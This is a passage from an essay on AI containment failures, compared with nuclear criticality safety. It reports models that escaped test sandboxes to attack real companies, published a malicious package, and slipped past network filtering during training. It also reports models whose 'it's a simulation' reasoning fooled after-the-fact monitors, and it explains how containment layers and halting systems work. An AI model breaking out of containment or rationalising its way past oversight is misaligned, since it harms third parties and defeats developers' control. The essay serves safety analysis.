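| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
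| An internal research model | Broke into a company unrelated to the test | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had already tried to abandon the task but couldn't |

In July, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. It found no single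 cause in their training.

The internal model in the third case had stopped on its own, but in most reruns it continued the attack. A single run may therefore end well by luck, as the bursts at Aberdeen Proving Ground did before the 1968 accident.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that did 1,000 such runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no incident at all. (Four of the six runs were of the same test, so the true rate must vary a lot from one test to another.)

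Meta had a similar case, also in a test run by Irregular. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration had given its model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its real-time detection and how it authorised weaker safeguards for testing.

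Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had built this test too, and that its fictional company had the same name as a real one. Google's model stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real.

Three companies' tests failed for much the same reason at one supplier. Criticality engineers would call this a common-cause failure, which the double contingency principle is meant to guard against. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. One mistake in that configuration was enough to give internet access to a model that had been instructed to break into a system.

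### A failure during training

The incident that led OpenAI to stop work in September happened during training rather than testing. On 20 September, an internal research model was practising tasks that involved searching for information. It was supposed to be offline, but it found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send a question to a chatbot outside the company. The contact itself seems to have done no damage.

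TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It blocked the route at two independent layers, so that a fault in one would no longer leave it open. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead.

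This matters for premise 5 because the developer hadn't yet started testing for danger. In the criticality proposal, training each small model is just preparation for the measurement, but with reinforcement learning the model is already acting during training.

### What containment and halting can do

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company now handles models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on containment and monitoring.

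It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can use, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole computing cluster. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so staff can find and fix weaknesses. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

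OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down. It works on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a model even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into their program.

On 20 September, a halt within 35 seconds of the human acknowledgment would have ended the run about 19 minutes after the behaviour began, instead of nearly three hours. Most of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. That delay is more serious with many agents. OpenAI used 10,000 of them on one mathematics problem, and if that many had the same access for 18 minutes, they could do 3,000 hours of work before anyone reacted.

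Halting a model also can't undo what it has already done. The package that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. If a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) had been copied outside the company, stopping the original would not stop the copy.

A developer can sometimes reverse training, though, if it notices a problem in time. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat on its training tasks, so it went back to a copy from before the behaviour appeared and discarded three days of training. This resembles the rule at the Raleigh Reactor that whoever adds fuel must be ready to take it out.

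A model's own reasoning can mislead the monitors that review it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Those that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The neutron detectors at Vinca also misled people, but the chain reaction didn't produce explanations that affected the reading.

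Containment is also temporary. Before OpenAI releases a new model, its staff start using it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and requires tests of the model's behaviour first. A mistake in those tests can give a dangerous model this access before it is released.

### Why isolation is weaker than distance

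Distance protected remote experimenters even when they had misjudged k, because an unexpectedly reactive assembly was no more able to get through a concrete wall. In a hacking test, however, the developer is trying to measure the same ability that the sandbox has to withstand, so underestimating that ability can make both the forecast and the containment fail. OpenAI's use of its strongest models to attack its own barriers helps, but the fact that those models couldn't find a way out doesn't show that the next model will fail too.

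Isolation works better for some other dangers. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon can't make one from inside a sandbox, so the main risk before release is that somebody steals the model or misuses their access to it. With good enough security, a developer could probably test these capabilities past the threshold reasonably safely.

Another option is to test the model in a simulation, where its actions can't affect anything real. Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating, to see what would happen without its usual quality control. In later tests, a second AI model made up the result of every action, so no actual company was at risk when the first model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. This is probably the closest AI equivalent of working from a quarter of a mile away.

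A simulated test is less informative than a real one. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for the real world. A test with real internet access would have shown more about real-world behavior, but it would have been much more dangerous.

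### The reply that these were containment failures

One response is that these incidents show bad engineering rather than a flaw in the method. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, describes the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about the attacker. Anthropic believes that its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its models mostly used basic techniques, stayed focused on their assigned task, and didn't try to hide what they did. The safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. The known damage was limited, and nobody is reported to have been hurt.

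Los Alamos moved its experimenters away from their assemblies only after two deaths, whereas AI companies have started to make a similar change after much less serious accidents. If a test stays properly sealed, it matters less whether the model inside is above or below the threshold.

But in premise 5, experiments are safe because they stay below the threshold, whereas in this reply they are safe because they are contained. OpenAI had not yet judged any model to be at its Critical level when the Hugging Face breach happened, yet the models involved got out of their test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic's models got in mainly through weaknesses such as poor passwords, which don't take an exceptional hacker to exploit. So a model can do real harm well before it reaches the level at which a company's strictest rules apply.

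Better isolation would not have prevented every case either. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, not through a connection left open by mistake. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which some tests need to be realistic, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems.

The limited damage is weak evidence that the next model would also do little damage. Nobody stopped the Anthropic attacks while they were under way, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed them. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. The damage stayed small partly because the models were only trying to finish an exercise, and a more capable model with the same faults could do much more damage in seven months.

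OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case for a hacking test would have to show that the containment can hold a model whose hacking ability nobody has measured yet.
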